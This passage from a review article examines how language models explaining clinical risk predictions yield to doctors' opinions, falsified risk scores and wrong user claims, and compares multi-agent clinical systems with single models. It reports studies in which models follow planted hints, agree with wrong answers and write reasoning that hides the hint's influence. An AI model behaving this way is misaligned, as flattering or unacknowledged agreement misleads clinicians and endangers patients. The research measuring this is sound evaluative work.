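| Oxygen saturation 86% | left out | raises the risk |
| Urea nitrogen 46 | left out | raises the risk |
| Respiratory rate 28 | lowers the risk | raises the risk |
| The doctor's opinion | not mentioned | not mentioned |

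Every cited value is correct, but the two justifications share only one of the five findings and interpret it in opposite ways. Neither mentions the opinion, which is consistent with Afolabi and colleagues' finding that models often follow a planted hint without acknowledging it.

As in the tests of predictions, the researcher should also run the case several times without giving the model an opinion, to measure how much its reasons vary between runs. If those justifications share 60% of their findings on average, and justifications written for opposite opinions share 20%, the opinions probably account for the 40-point difference. The person who records how each finding was interpreted should not know which opinion the model received.

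A difference between the justifications is a sign of sycophancy if the findings and their interpretations move toward the doctor's opinion. A difference can also be a warning, as when the doctor expects recovery and the model's justification then emphasizes the saturation of 86%.

Language models can argue for either outcome when asked. To create training examples for their system, Jang and colleagues prompted a strong model to argue once for each possible outcome of every patient, including death in patients who had survived. A good argument for one outcome is therefore weak evidence for it, because the same model could probably have written a good argument for the other. Their system always presents both arguments, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient findings.

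Dang, Mazza and Pendgaonkar (2026), in *SICD*, measured how far a model's reasoning moves toward a false diagnosis as the prompt becomes more insistent. They wrote ten emergency cases, each with a correct diagnosis and an unsupported one from a different organ system. In one case, the patient had a blood clot in the lungs. The mildest prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, and the strongest told the model to "explain why this is actually Hashimoto's thyroiditis", a disease of the thyroid gland. A program then counted the disease-related concepts in the reasoning:

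score = correct-disease concepts / (correct-disease concepts + wrong-disease concepts)

Under the strongest prompt, the average score was 0.52 for Claude Haiku, 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.34 for a Llama model. In the thyroiditis case, GPT-4o-mini reorganized the evidence to fit the false diagnosis, while Claude Haiku rejected it and named the clot. Claude Haiku explicitly rejected the false diagnosis in 80% of cases.

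The low scores partly reflect the prompts. A model told to explain thyroiditis will mention the thyroid, even if only to disagree, and the program counts those mentions as wrong-disease concepts. The strongest prompt is also an instruction to argue for a conclusion, not an opinion the model is free to ignore. The score would be more informative if the doctor offered an opinion and asked only for the model's own assessment.

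### A falsified risk score

When a language model explains another model's prediction, the score can influence its answer, just as a doctor's opinion can. A researcher can test this by giving the model the same record twice, once with the real score of 0.42 and once with a false score of 0.05, and asking each time whether it agrees and why. If the model agrees with both scores and gives reasons for each, its agreement provides little information about the patient.

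If the task is to suggest what might have led XGBoost to a high score, the explanation should argue for a high score. EviGen explicitly instructs its language model to do this. But adding a statement of agreement with the score is a problem, because a doctor will take it as a second opinion.

Suppose the model agrees with 95% of correct scores and 90% of falsified ones. A doctor who thinks a score has an 80% chance of being correct reads that the model agrees. The chance should then rise only to

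(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.81

She has learned almost nothing, although the explanation may have made her much more confident.

*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026) examined this kind of agreement using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The models explained predictions of in-hospital death and indicated whether they agreed with them. When the researchers then expressed doubt, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, frequently reversed their position. Models with enhanced reasoning were more stable, but their stability was limited.

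The pilot also found that the models relied heavily on the supplied prediction rather than the true outcome. Nobody could expect them to predict every death, but if their agreement reflected an independent reading of the record, they should have agreed less often with predictions that turned out to be wrong. A doctor most needs an independent check when the prediction is wrong, and a model that follows the score gives her reasons to believe the error. If it then changes its answer when she expresses doubt, it has agreed first with the score and then with her, without any new information about the patient.

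The pilot's abstract gives the direction of these results but no reversal rates, sample sizes, model names or wording of the challenges. Readers therefore can't judge how large the effects were, or how much of the instability would have remained after a neutral follow-up question. The abstract also says that relying on the supplied prediction made the explanations less "faithful", but an explanation can correctly describe what produced the score even if it disagrees with the true outcome.

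### Scoring the answer and the reasoning separately

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured how often a user's wrong claim changed a model's answer and how often it changed the reasoning. They tested five models on four sets of questions about images, including 150 yes-or-no questions about pathology. They kept only the questions a model first answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer to each. Two language models judged whether the reasoning and the answer had each yielded to the user's claim, and a third settled disagreements. Reasoning counted as sycophantic if it treated the claim as a reason to change course instead of testing it against the image.

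The table shows how often the reasoning gave way on the pathology questions.

| Model | Claim came with the question | Claim came after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.4% |

These rates are alarming but hard to interpret, because many of the model's initial answers may have been guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially answered 94 of the 150 questions correctly, and guessing alone would have given about 75. If each answer was either reliably correct or a coin flip, about 38 of the 94 were reliable and 56 were lucky guesses. On most of the questions that Islam and colleagues kept, the model may therefore have had little reason to prefer its own answer to the user's.

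A flat assertion led the models to adopt the wrong answer more often than a claim of authority or an appeal to what other people believed. When the claim came with the question, the models adopted the wrong answer in 57.9% of cases after a flat assertion and 45.1% after a claim of authority, across all the image questions. This fits the earlier suspicion that models treat a hint worded as a fact differently from one worded as an opinion.

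When models gave in to the claim, they usually changed both their answer and their reasoning to fit it. The rates of the two changes differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points when the claim came with the question and 0.8 points when it came later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to keep the right answer after sycophantic reasoning, doing so in 3.3% of single-turn cases.

This might suggest that the case of the invented patient, whose reasons changed while the risk stayed at 0.42, is rare. But these questions had short, definite answers. Reasoning that accepts "yes" can hardly end in "no", whereas a risk of 0.42 is compatible with many different emphases. The judges also saw the reasoning and the answer together, so a changed answer may have made them more likely to consider the reasoning sycophantic. (Their labels did agree well with those of three of the paper's authors,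 with kappas of 0.83 to 0.93 on 200 cases.)

Islam and colleagues tested whether the changed reasoning caused the changed answers, using questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the model's sycophantic reasoning with its own earlier, correct reasoning, left the user's claim in place and had the model answer again. The new answer was correct for 79.2% of the mathematics problems but only 31.4% of the pathology questions.

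Islam and colleagues emphasize the mathematics figure and conclude that the answer depends on the reasoning. The pathology figure is more relevant to medicine, and it suggests the opposite. In about two-thirds of the pathology cases, the model didn't return to the correct answer even when its own correct reasoning was restored, so something other than the sycophantic reasoning had probably changed the answer. Even the mathematics result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the restored reasoning may have included the answer, which the model then only had to repeat.

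### Whether reasoning prevents sycophancy or hides it

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that writing out reasons before answering can help a model detect a user's mistake, but can also lead it to justify agreeing with the user. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with definite answers, mostly general knowledge and mathematics, and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. Some prompts added a user's opinion ("I think the answer might be..."), and others attributed the suggestion to a Stanford professor. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

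The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested wrong one.

| Model | User's opinion, direct answer | User's opinion, with reasoning | Professor's opinion, direct answer | Professor's opinion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
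| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, often a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse in both conditions. All six are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Feng and colleagues then examined the reasoning that still ended in the suggested answer. On questions with definite answers, the reasoning was most often inconsistent. It supported a different answer, or none, before the conclusion switched to the user's. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions without definite answers, the model usually gave the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks.

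They describe all of these patterns as masking sycophancy, but some are easier to detect than others. A doctor who reads to the end can notice that a conclusion contradicts the argument before it. Some of the calculation errors might have occurred without any opinion in the prompt. One-sidedness is harder to detect because every sentence can be true. It is also the pattern to expect in clinical prediction, where most patients have some findings that suggest death and others that suggest survival. The two justifications for the invented patient are one-sided in this way.

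The style of a justification is of little help in detecting whether an opinion in the prompt influenced it. Feng and colleagues compared reasoning written with and without such an opinion and found hardly any difference in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or emotional tone.

In three of the models, the researchers also tracked how strongly the internal activity favored each answer as the reasoning progressed. In some cases, the activity first favored the user's answer and then shifted away from it, and the model resisted the suggestion. The reasoning in those cases usually didn't mention the opinion. Part of this shift is guaranteed because the researchers grouped the cases by their final answers. But the early preference for the user's answer suggests that an opinion can affect the model without showing in what it writes.

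### When the user also gives reasons

Users often give reasons for their beliefs, which the model can repeat. In a preprint summarized in Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee separated the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of wrong reasoning. Their benchmark has 1,430 multiple-choice medical questions and 294 mathematics problems. They tested ten open-weight models with 13 kinds of prompt, including some in which the user gave a wrong answer, wrong reasoning or both.

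In seven of the ten models, the wrong answer and the wrong reasoning together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that a defense has to deal with both, although Yesil Science concludes that neutralizing one is enough. Suppose a wrong answer lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, wrong reasoning lowers it by 15, and both together lower it by 25. Removing only the wrong reasoning would recover just 5 points, leaving a loss of 20. When two harmful influences overlap like this, either one alone can cause most of the combined loss.

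The protective prompt that told models to verify the reasoning first helped some of the ten models, had no effect on others, and made four worse. Its effect was more closely related to the models' reasoning ability than to their size. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that reasoning protected most models but not all. A hospital should therefore test such a prompt on its own model before using it.

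Models adopted 78% of wrong answers that matched a common mistake, but only 39% of less plausible ones. Tests with obviously wrong suggestions, such as thyroiditis in a patient with a blood clot, therefore probably underestimate how often models would agree with a doctor's realistic mistake.

MISP-Bench mainly shows how the two parts of a false belief affect the model's answer. A researcher could test whether the user's reasoning also appears in the justification by recording how many of the user's arguments the model repeats and whether it presents them as its own.

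### Combining the measures in MedOmni-45°

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tried to summarize a model's accuracy, resistance to hints and openness about them in one number. They gave seven models 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions, first without a hint and then with seven kinds of hint, each pointing to two different options in turn. The hint could be:

- a supposed clinical guideline
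- a user's suggestion
- highlighting on one option
- information from an unreliable source
- an answer implied by structured data
- a preference built into the description of how the response would be scored
- a reference to the model's own earlier response

They then calculated three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of questions the model answers correctly without a hint.
- **Anti-sycophancy** is 1 minus the share of hinted prompts on which the model switches to the hinted option.
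- **CoT faithfulness** concerns whether the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) acknowledges the hint when the model switches. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judges this.

The printed formula for CoT faithfulness doesn't match the results. It divides the number of acknowledged switches by the number of hinted prompts. If a model switches on 20 of 100 hinted prompts and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, it would score 12%, and a model that never switched would score zero. The best model, QwQ-32B, scored up to 84%, so by this formula it would have switched on at least 84% of prompts. In the version published in 2026, Ji and colleagues label the plotted scores as conditional probabilities, so the scores are almost certainly the share of switches that were acknowledged. In the example, that would be 12 out of 20, or 60%.

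A weighted sum of anti-sycophancy and CoT faithfulness gives a safety score. The researchers plot it against accuracy and draw a line at 45°, where the two are equal. The paper gives neither the weights nor the formula for the angle, but the natural choice is

angle = arctan(safety / accuracy)

With equal weights, the model in the example has a safety score of (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. If its accuracy is 0.80, its angle is arctan(0.70/0.80) = 41.2°. QwQ-32B had the angle closest to the line, 43.81°. Its accuracy was 78.2%, so under this interpretation its safety score was about 75%.

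An angle is a poor way to rank models, because it measures balance rather than quality. A model with 40% accuracy and 40% safety would reach a perfect 45°. One with 82.8% accuracy and 78% safety would beat QwQ-32B on both measures but get a lower angle, 43.3°. Equal scores also have no special meaning, since accuracy measures correct answers and safety measures reactions to hints.

Ji and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and safety, with a correlation of −0.53. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.37, so there may be no trade-off. The models' accuracies also differed little, from 78.2% to 82.8%. One model, o4-mini-high, often gave no explicit reasoning, and the researchers excluded it from the faithfulness scores, so its safety score is hard to interpret.

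On the 500 questions from an existing public collection, CoT faithfulness and anti-sycophancy had a correlation of −0.72, which means that models that gave way more often tended to be more open about it. Ji and colleagues also misinterpret this correlation, concluding that those models were less open.

The separate scores are more useful than the angle. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high resisted hints about 10 percentage points more often than the open-source models. But when a hint changed GPT-4o's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about 20% to 30% of the time, so a doctor reading that reasoning would usually have had no warning. GPT-4o's safety score was therefore low even though the model was relatively hard to mislead.

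## Setting up a structured multi-agent system for comparison

Most of the justifications tested so far came from a single model that read a case and wrote everything itself. A structured multi-agent system divides the case among several agents. Comparing the two fairly requires knowing what information each agent receives, what it writes and how the system settles disagreements. It also requires knowing whether using several agents makes the predictions more accurate, because readers may prefer a justification only because its prediction is more accurate.

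### Specialists who report to a lead agent

Many systems imitate a hospital's multidisciplinary team, in which specialists from several departments discuss a patient. *ColaCare* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to predictions from health records. *D2MDT* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) developed it further to predict death in the hospital.

D2MDT starts with three conventional models trained on data from past patients. Each estimates the patient's risk, and SHAP identifies the measurements that contributed most to the estimate. The system puts these measurements on an evidence card, with the latest value and recent trend of each. For the invented 74-year-old, a card might list a lactate of 1.6 that has fallen sharply.

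The system then assigns three agents to hospital departments that match the patient's abnormal measurements. One agent always covers blood circulation. Each agent sees the patient's details from its department's viewpoint, searches a medical reference work for relevant passages, and writes a risk judgment with reasons and evidence. A lead agent combines the three opinions into a report and separates points of agreement from remaining disputes. In later rounds, the agents see only short summaries of these points and of their own previous positions. The discussion ends when little disagreement remains, or after three rounds.

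A small network makes the final prediction, not the agents. A text model turns the agents' report into a vector, and the network combines it with the conventional models' own vectors to calculate the risk. The report could therefore have little effect on the prediction.

*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (2026) describes a simpler team. It predicts stroke, brain hemorrhage, paraplegia or coma after emergency surgery for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Agents in the roles of surgeon, anesthesiologist and neurologist read the same description of the patient, and each gives a probability and its reasons. A supervisor agent leads the discussion until the three probabilities are within 0.1 of one another or 17 rounds have passed, then averages them. The agents almost always reached a consensus. In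 the descriptions of the earlier group of patients, the researchers filled in missing measurements with statistical estimates and didn't mark them, so an agent could ground its reasons in a lactate value that nobody had measured.

Fixed roles can be wasteful, since a neurologist may have nothing to add about a patient with a skin infection. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, built CAMP, which chooses a new panel for each patient. An agent in the role of attending physician reads the hospital note and accepts or rejects each diagnosis on a list of candidates. It then picks three specialists and tells each one which findings to concentrate on. The specialists see the note and the whole list. For every diagnosis, each specialist votes to keep it, refuse it or stay neutral, and supplies a quotation, a confidence score and a reason. The votes determine what happens next:

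- If at least two specialists agree and nobody opposes them, their vote decides.
- If two or three are neutral, the attending physician's first judgment stands.
- If one votes to keep the diagnosis and another to refuse it, the attending physician reads the arguments and decides.

In one published example, two specialist agents rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no abscess and no signs of wider inflammation. The infectious disease agent voted to keep the diagnosis because of redness and swelling. The attending physician agent correctly sided with the infectious disease agent.

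### Rules, solvers and trained supervisors

Other systems leave part of the decision to a program. *CARE* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) is designed to use a strong commercial model, GPT-5, without sending it any patient's measurements. GPT-5 first writes a scale of five categories, from "very likely stable" to "very likely worsening", and specifies the evidence each one requires. A program on the hospital's own computers then places the patient in a category using a few basic measurements. Next, a local language model requests further measurements, such as lactate or urine output.

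GPT-5 next receives the patient's category and a list of the available types of measurement, without their values. It then suggests which other categories to consider. The local program checks this advice against the actual values and updates the category. The local model makes the decision, but a final check can cancel a warning if too few objective findings support it. When the evidence conflicts, the outcome depends on GPT-5's scale, the program's rules and the local model's judgment.

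*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a logic solver to choose between arguments. One agent proposes a treatment, and a second asks standard questions about it, such as whether it has side effects. If an answer reveals a problem, the first agent writes a counterargument. A third agent records which arguments attack which others. The solver accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if a further argument defeats the attacker.

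In their example, an 18-year-old woman with migraines and a tremor needs a drug to prevent the headaches. The agents propose valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. They also give two counterarguments to valproic acid: it can harm the liver and cause birth defects, and it could worsen her tremor. No other argument defeats these, so the solver rejects valproic acid and leaves the other two drugs as equally acceptable. A doctor would probably choose propranolol because it is also a standard treatment for tremor, but the solver can't take this into account because no agent raised it.

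Prompts alone direct the agents in these systems. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, also trained the supervisor agent, which grades the evidence that a gene causes a disease, from "no known disease relationship" to "definitive". The supervisor reads the abstracts of research articles and decides which of six specialist agents should read which article in full. Each specialist looks for one kind of experimental evidence, such as animal models, and returns its findings with a short explanation. The supervisor weighs these findings and chooses the grade.

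Lee and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding the supervisor during training. When they rewarded only correct grades, the accuracy of a system built on the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 19.5% to 73.2%, but its evidence score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly reported evidence, fell from 0.417 to 0.392. When they also rewarded the supervisor for sending the right articles to the right specialists, the evidence score rose to 0.520 and accuracy stayed at 73.2%. An accurate system can therefore produce poor evidence summaries, so a researcher has to check them separately.

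### The case for dividing the work

Lee and colleagues argue that separate summaries let a clinician inspect each type of evidence and revise it when a new study appears, which is harder when one model combines all the evidence. Lu and colleagues value the record of votes and arguments because it lets a reviewer see how the system reached each decision. Liang and colleagues make a similar case for linking every opinion to a department and to specific measurements.

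The invented 74-year-old shows why this could help. An agent responsible for reporting all lactate results would have to list both the 4.8 on arrival and the 1.6 after fluids, whereas a single model could mention only the one that supports its conclusion. If the respiratory agent's report indicated that the patient was in danger and the metabolic agent's report indicated that treatment was working, the doctor would see that the evidence was mixed. If the final risk turned out to be wrong, she could look for the step that introduced the error.

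These are good reasons to want separate summaries, but a single model can write them too. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the single agent also had to list its evidence by type and article. With the same small model and both kinds of reward, it was more accurate than the team (78.6% versus 73.2%) and had a better evidence score (0.557 versus 0.520). The comparison somewhat favored the single agent, because its reward directly covered the evidence it reported, while the supervisor's covered only which specialists it called. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the single agent's better results but prefer the team because each specialist explains its findings, though a researcher could ask the single agent for those explanations too.

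A stronger reason to use several agents is that they can make disagreement visible, whereas a model writing one answer tends to settle on one view. But the system has to preserve that disagreement. In one case from Liang and colleagues, the agents disagreed in the first round and agreed in the second, and the final report recorded no minority view, so a doctor who read only that report would not know the agents had disagreed.

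### Whether the agents predict better

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He et al., 2025) compared agents with single language models and conventional methods. The table shows AUROCs for predicting death and readmission within 30 days in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and for predicting death among COVID-19 patients at a Chinese hospital.

| Method | Death, MIMIC-IV | Readmission, MIMIC-IV | Death, COVID-19 |
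|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.769 | 0.627 | 0.897 |
| ColaCare with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.829 | 0.689 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.860 | 0.627 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 0.840 | 0.739 | 0.856 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.981 |
| AdaCare | 0.943 | 0.823 | 0.990 |

ColaCare raised its base model's AUROC by about 0.06 on both MIMIC-IV tasks but not on the COVID-19 task. Each test had only 200 patients, and the mortality scores have standard deviations of about 0.045, so the gain of 0.06 is uncertain. On every task, at least one language model working alone did better than ColaCare.

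The paper concludes that conventional models outperform all the language-model methods. AdaCare and four similar models, which use a patient's measurements over time, did so on both MIMIC-IV tasks. On the COVID-19 task, however, GPT-4o alone did better than all of these except AdaCare. XGBoost scored well below ColaCare on MIMIC-IV mortality, perhaps because it received data only from the latest visit.

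In this test by Liang and colleagues, ColaCare worked from text without training on the task. It reached 0.882 for MIMIC-IV mortality, slightly above the 0.874 of their own D2MDT. D2MDT did better on AUPRC (0.653 versus 0.632), which gives more weight to how many of the patients with high predicted risks actually die. Both differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty. Removing D2MDT's mix of different conventional models lowered its AUPRC to 0.579, while removing the assignment of departments lowered it only to 0.633. Liang and colleagues kept the agents' report in every version they tested, so these results can't show how much the discussion itself added.

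Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 hospital notes. After reading about the hospital stay, CAMP had to select the correct diagnoses from a list, which is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting. The scores below are macro F1, which rises as the system misses fewer correct diagnoses and accepts fewer wrong ones. In the majority vote, several agents answered the same prompt.

| Model | Single agent | Majority vote | CAMP |
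|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.68 | 85.84 | 87.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.78 | 74.00 | 82.20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.12 | 78.17 | 85.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.95 | not tested | 91.31 |

CAMP helped every model, but GPT-5.4 gained only 1.36 points. With CAMP, GPT-5.4 selected exactly the right diagnoses for 75.65% of patients, up from 74.65%, or 20 more patients out of 2,000. Stronger models may have less to gain from a panel. With Gemma, two other multi-agent methods scored slightly higher than CAMP, despite the paper's claim that CAMP was always among the best two.

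Dividing the work carefully should help most when the evidence conflicts. To test this, Liu and colleagues built MIMIC-DOS, a set of 1,000 hours from intensive-care stays. In each hour, the patient reported no pain and was calm or lightly sedated, but had dangerously low blood pressure for more than five minutes. The task was to predict whether the patient's organ function would worsen in the next 12 hours, as it did in half of the cases.

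The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of worsening patients the system flags and the share of other patients it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. CARE scored 0.546 with gpt-oss-120b as the local model, compared with 0.516 for that model alone. A difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. With two other local models, CARE scored 0.504 and 0.495. Conventional models trained on 400 labeled cases scored 0.572 to 0.607.

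Liu and colleagues emphasize that CARE's errors were more balanced. It flagged 52.2% of the worsening patients and correctly left 57.0% of the others unflagged, while the corresponding figures for gpt-oss-120b alone were 19.8% and 83.4%. But lowering a cautious model's threshold also makes it flag more patients, so balance alone doesn't show better reasoning. There is also no good evidence that CARE is especially suited to conflicting evidence, since its advantage over the single model was slightly larger (0.565 versus 0.515) on a smaller set of 200 cases in which the bedside impression and the measurements both gave cause for concern.

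The aortic surgery study has the clearest design. The researchers ran each model as a single surgeon agent and as a team, both with and without statistics from 533 earlier patients showing how those who had complications differed from those who didn't. They tested all the versions on 230 other patients from the same period (30 with complications) and 120 patients from the following year (19 with complications). The table shows the AUROCs.

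| Model and information | Same period, single | Same period, team | Following year, single | Following year, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.703 | 0.784 | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 with statistics | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.788 | 0.828 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.653 | 0.746 | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with statistics | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.801 |

The team scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant. On average, using the team raised the score by 0.058 in the first group and 0.034 in the second, while providing statistics about earlier patients raised it by 0.085 and 0.091. This suggests that the statistics helped more than discussion did, although the study had too few complications to rule out a useful benefit from the team. A conventional random forest scored 0.786 in the first group, not significantly worse than the best GPT-5 team.

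### Controls for a fair comparison

To find out what the agents themselves contribute, a researcher has to keep five other things the same.

**The base model.** On MIMIC-IV mortality, GPT-4o alone scored 0.091 higher than DeepSeek-V3 alone, while adding ColaCare to DeepSeek-V3 raised its score by 0.061. A researcher who compared a team of GPT-4o agents with a single DeepSeek-V3 would therefore attribute to the agents a gain that came from the better model.

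Both systems need the same patient measurements and notes, recorded up to the same moment. If only the agents can look up earlier visits, they may appear to reason better just because they have more information. Liu and colleagues handled this well by giving CARE and the other language-model methods the same 22 features, although CARE retrieved some of them only on request.

Multi-agent systems usually use more computation than a single model because the agents produce and read far more text. With Llama-3.1-70B, CAMP used about 15,500 tokens per patient and the single agent about 1,900. A single model can also improve when it reasons at greater length. On medical exam questions in *MedAgentBoard*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.5% when it answered directly, and ColaCare raised that to 84.7%. But DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 87.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 89.9% when it did so several times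 and took the most common answer. A comparison with direct answers alone would therefore credit the agents with gains that a single model could have achieved through extra reasoning.

Lu and colleagues included a single model that answered ten times, using about 19,000 tokens, and its score barely improved. This is a weak control because they report running all models at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a vote among ten answers could hardly help. A majority vote among agents with identical prompts nevertheless raised Llama's score by seven points, which is odd at temperature 0. Perhaps the agents received a different prompt from the single model's, or had to answer in a different format.

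The single model should follow the same steps as the agents and fill in the same form, because the EviGen experiment showed that layout alone can greatly raise the share of justifications that pass a grounding check. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a control for patients with several diseases in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*. One agent proposed a treatment plan directly, another first listed the goals and possible drug conflicts, and a third did the same but could call in specialists. The researchers concluded that a single agent did as well as the team. Their four cases are too few to rule out a difference, but other studies could easily copy the design.

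In the first group of aortic surgery patients, the GPT-5 team with statistics scored 0.139 higher than the single GPT-5 agent without them, a statistically significant difference. But giving the single agent the same statistics accounts for 0.110 of that difference, which leaves 0.029 for the team. With the statistics, the team's summaries also more often mentioned the variables that the prompt marked as significant, so a change in the written reasons may also come from the prompt.

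A trained risk model can have an even larger effect. For MIMIC-IV mortality, a single language model without examples scored 0.733 and D2MDT scored 0.874, but RETAIN, a conventional model with no agents, scored 0.871. Studies that compare only explanations also need to control for the risk model, which is why Zhu, Xie and colleagues had their single model and four agents explain the same XGBoost scores.

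A researcher can apply these controls by improving the single model one step at a time. Suppose it scores 0.80 with one short prompt, 0.84 when it also gets the agents' guidelines and risk score, 0.85 when it also follows their steps and output format, and 0.86 when it can also use as many tokens as they do. If the agents score 0.865 as a team, they beat the first version by 0.065, but only their 0.005 lead over the last version is evidence for dividing the work among agents.

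## Comparing standalone justifications with agents' evidence summaries

Zhu and colleagues kept three of these five controls when they compared a standalone model with a chain of agents. Both systems used the same base model and patient data, and explained risks predicted by the same XGBoost model. But the agents used more computation and followed different instructions. The agents' explanations cited guidelines far more often, while the standalone model's explanations matched the actual reasons for XGBoost's predictions somewhat more closely. Only the difference in guideline citations is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the agents' instructions probably explain most of it.

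### One prompt against four agents

The 2,353 stays came from the demonstration version of eICU, a multi-hospital database. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.855 (95% interval 0.796 to 0.906) on 471 test stays. A logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read directly, reached 0.823 (0.752 to 0.886) and did slightly better on AUPRC (0.345 versus 0.332). A hospital with these results could reasonably choose the regression and have less need of a language model to explain it.

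From the test patients, the researchers selected 38 with low, intermediate and high predicted risks. Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, then explained each risk in two ways. As a standalone model, it received one prompt with the patient's first-day data and the predicted probability of death. In the agent version, it took four roles in turn:

- The data interpreter describes the patient's values.
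- The guideline consultant applies formal clinical criteria to them.
- The differential reasoner considers what could be causing the patient's condition.
- The synthesizer writes the final explanation.

All four agents are the same model with different prompts, so the chain resembles a single model working through a case in four steps. Zhu and colleagues appear to have scored only the finished explanations. The evidence summaries from the first three agents may have been better or worse than the text the synthesizer wrote from them.

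Most of the scores cover only 14 of the 38 cases, because SHAP values for individual patients were not available for the rest. The table gives the results with 95% intervals. The last column is a rough calculation from the published intervals, assuming the two sets of explanations are independent.

| Measure | Standalone model | Agents | Agents minus standalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top SHAP features | 0.171 (0.075 to 0.279) | 0.077 (0.018 to 0.143) | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |
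| Agreement with the predicted risk direction | 92.9% (78.6 to 100) | 78.6% (57.1 to 100) | −14 points (−38 to 10) |
| Guideline grounding | 0.143 (0.071 to 0.238) | 0.762 (0.571 to 0.929) | 0.62 (0.42 to 0.82) |
| Value specificity | 0.143 (0.029 to 0.300) | 0.236 (0.093 to 0.407) | 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.30) |
| Plausibility | 0.671 (0.571 to 0.764) | 0.700 (0.557 to 0.843) | 0.03 (−0.14 to 0.20) |
| Outcome leakage | 1 of 38 | 0 of 38 | |

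### How close the reasons came to XGBoost's

The overlap score compares the reasons in an explanation with the three features that had the largest SHAP values for that patient:

overlap = features in both lists / features in either list

Suppose the top features for the invented 74-year-old are age, oxygen saturation and urea nitrogen. An explanation that cites age, oxygen saturation and lactate shares two of them, and the two lists contain four different features, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. An explanation that cites lactate, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation shares only one, and the lists contain five different features, so it scores 1/5 = 0.2.

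Both systems did badly on this measure. Each averaged less than 0.2, the score for giving three reasons and always getting exactly one right. Half of the standalone model's explanations shared no feature with XGBoost's top three. The paper doesn't compare either system with random choice, but if XGBoost had 20 features, picking three at random would give an average overlap of about 0.09. The agents' average is slightly below that, and the standalone model's interval includes it, so there is no good evidence that either system identified XGBoost's top features better than chance.

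Both systems had to guess without the SHAP values, and several features of the study made guessing harder, which makes this result less surprising.

The language model and XGBoost received different versions of the data, because Zhu and colleagues removed implausible values from the prompts but left XGBoost's inputs unchanged. In the cleaned data, mean arterial pressure was missing from 84.7% of rows and temperature from 93.4%. XGBoost's predictions could have depended on a faulty blood pressure reading that had been removed from the prompts, or on the fact that a value was missing, so a perfect score may have been impossible for some patients.

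The comparison also required matching the wording of each explanation to XGBoost's features. "Kidney failure" in an explanation could refer to urea nitrogen or to creatinine, and if the matching rule picks the wrong one, the explanation loses credit. This could lower the agents' scores more, since an agent that reasons in terms of diagnoses will write more such phrases.

The agents' reasons may also have differed from XGBoost's because the agents followed guidelines. Age was the most influential feature in XGBoost overall, but some common criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, don't use age. One set counts a respiratory rate of 22 or more as a warning sign. An agent applying it to the invented patient would cite her rate of 28, regardless of how much that rate affected XGBoost's prediction. The paper doesn't name the guidelines its agents used, so this is only a possible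 explanation.

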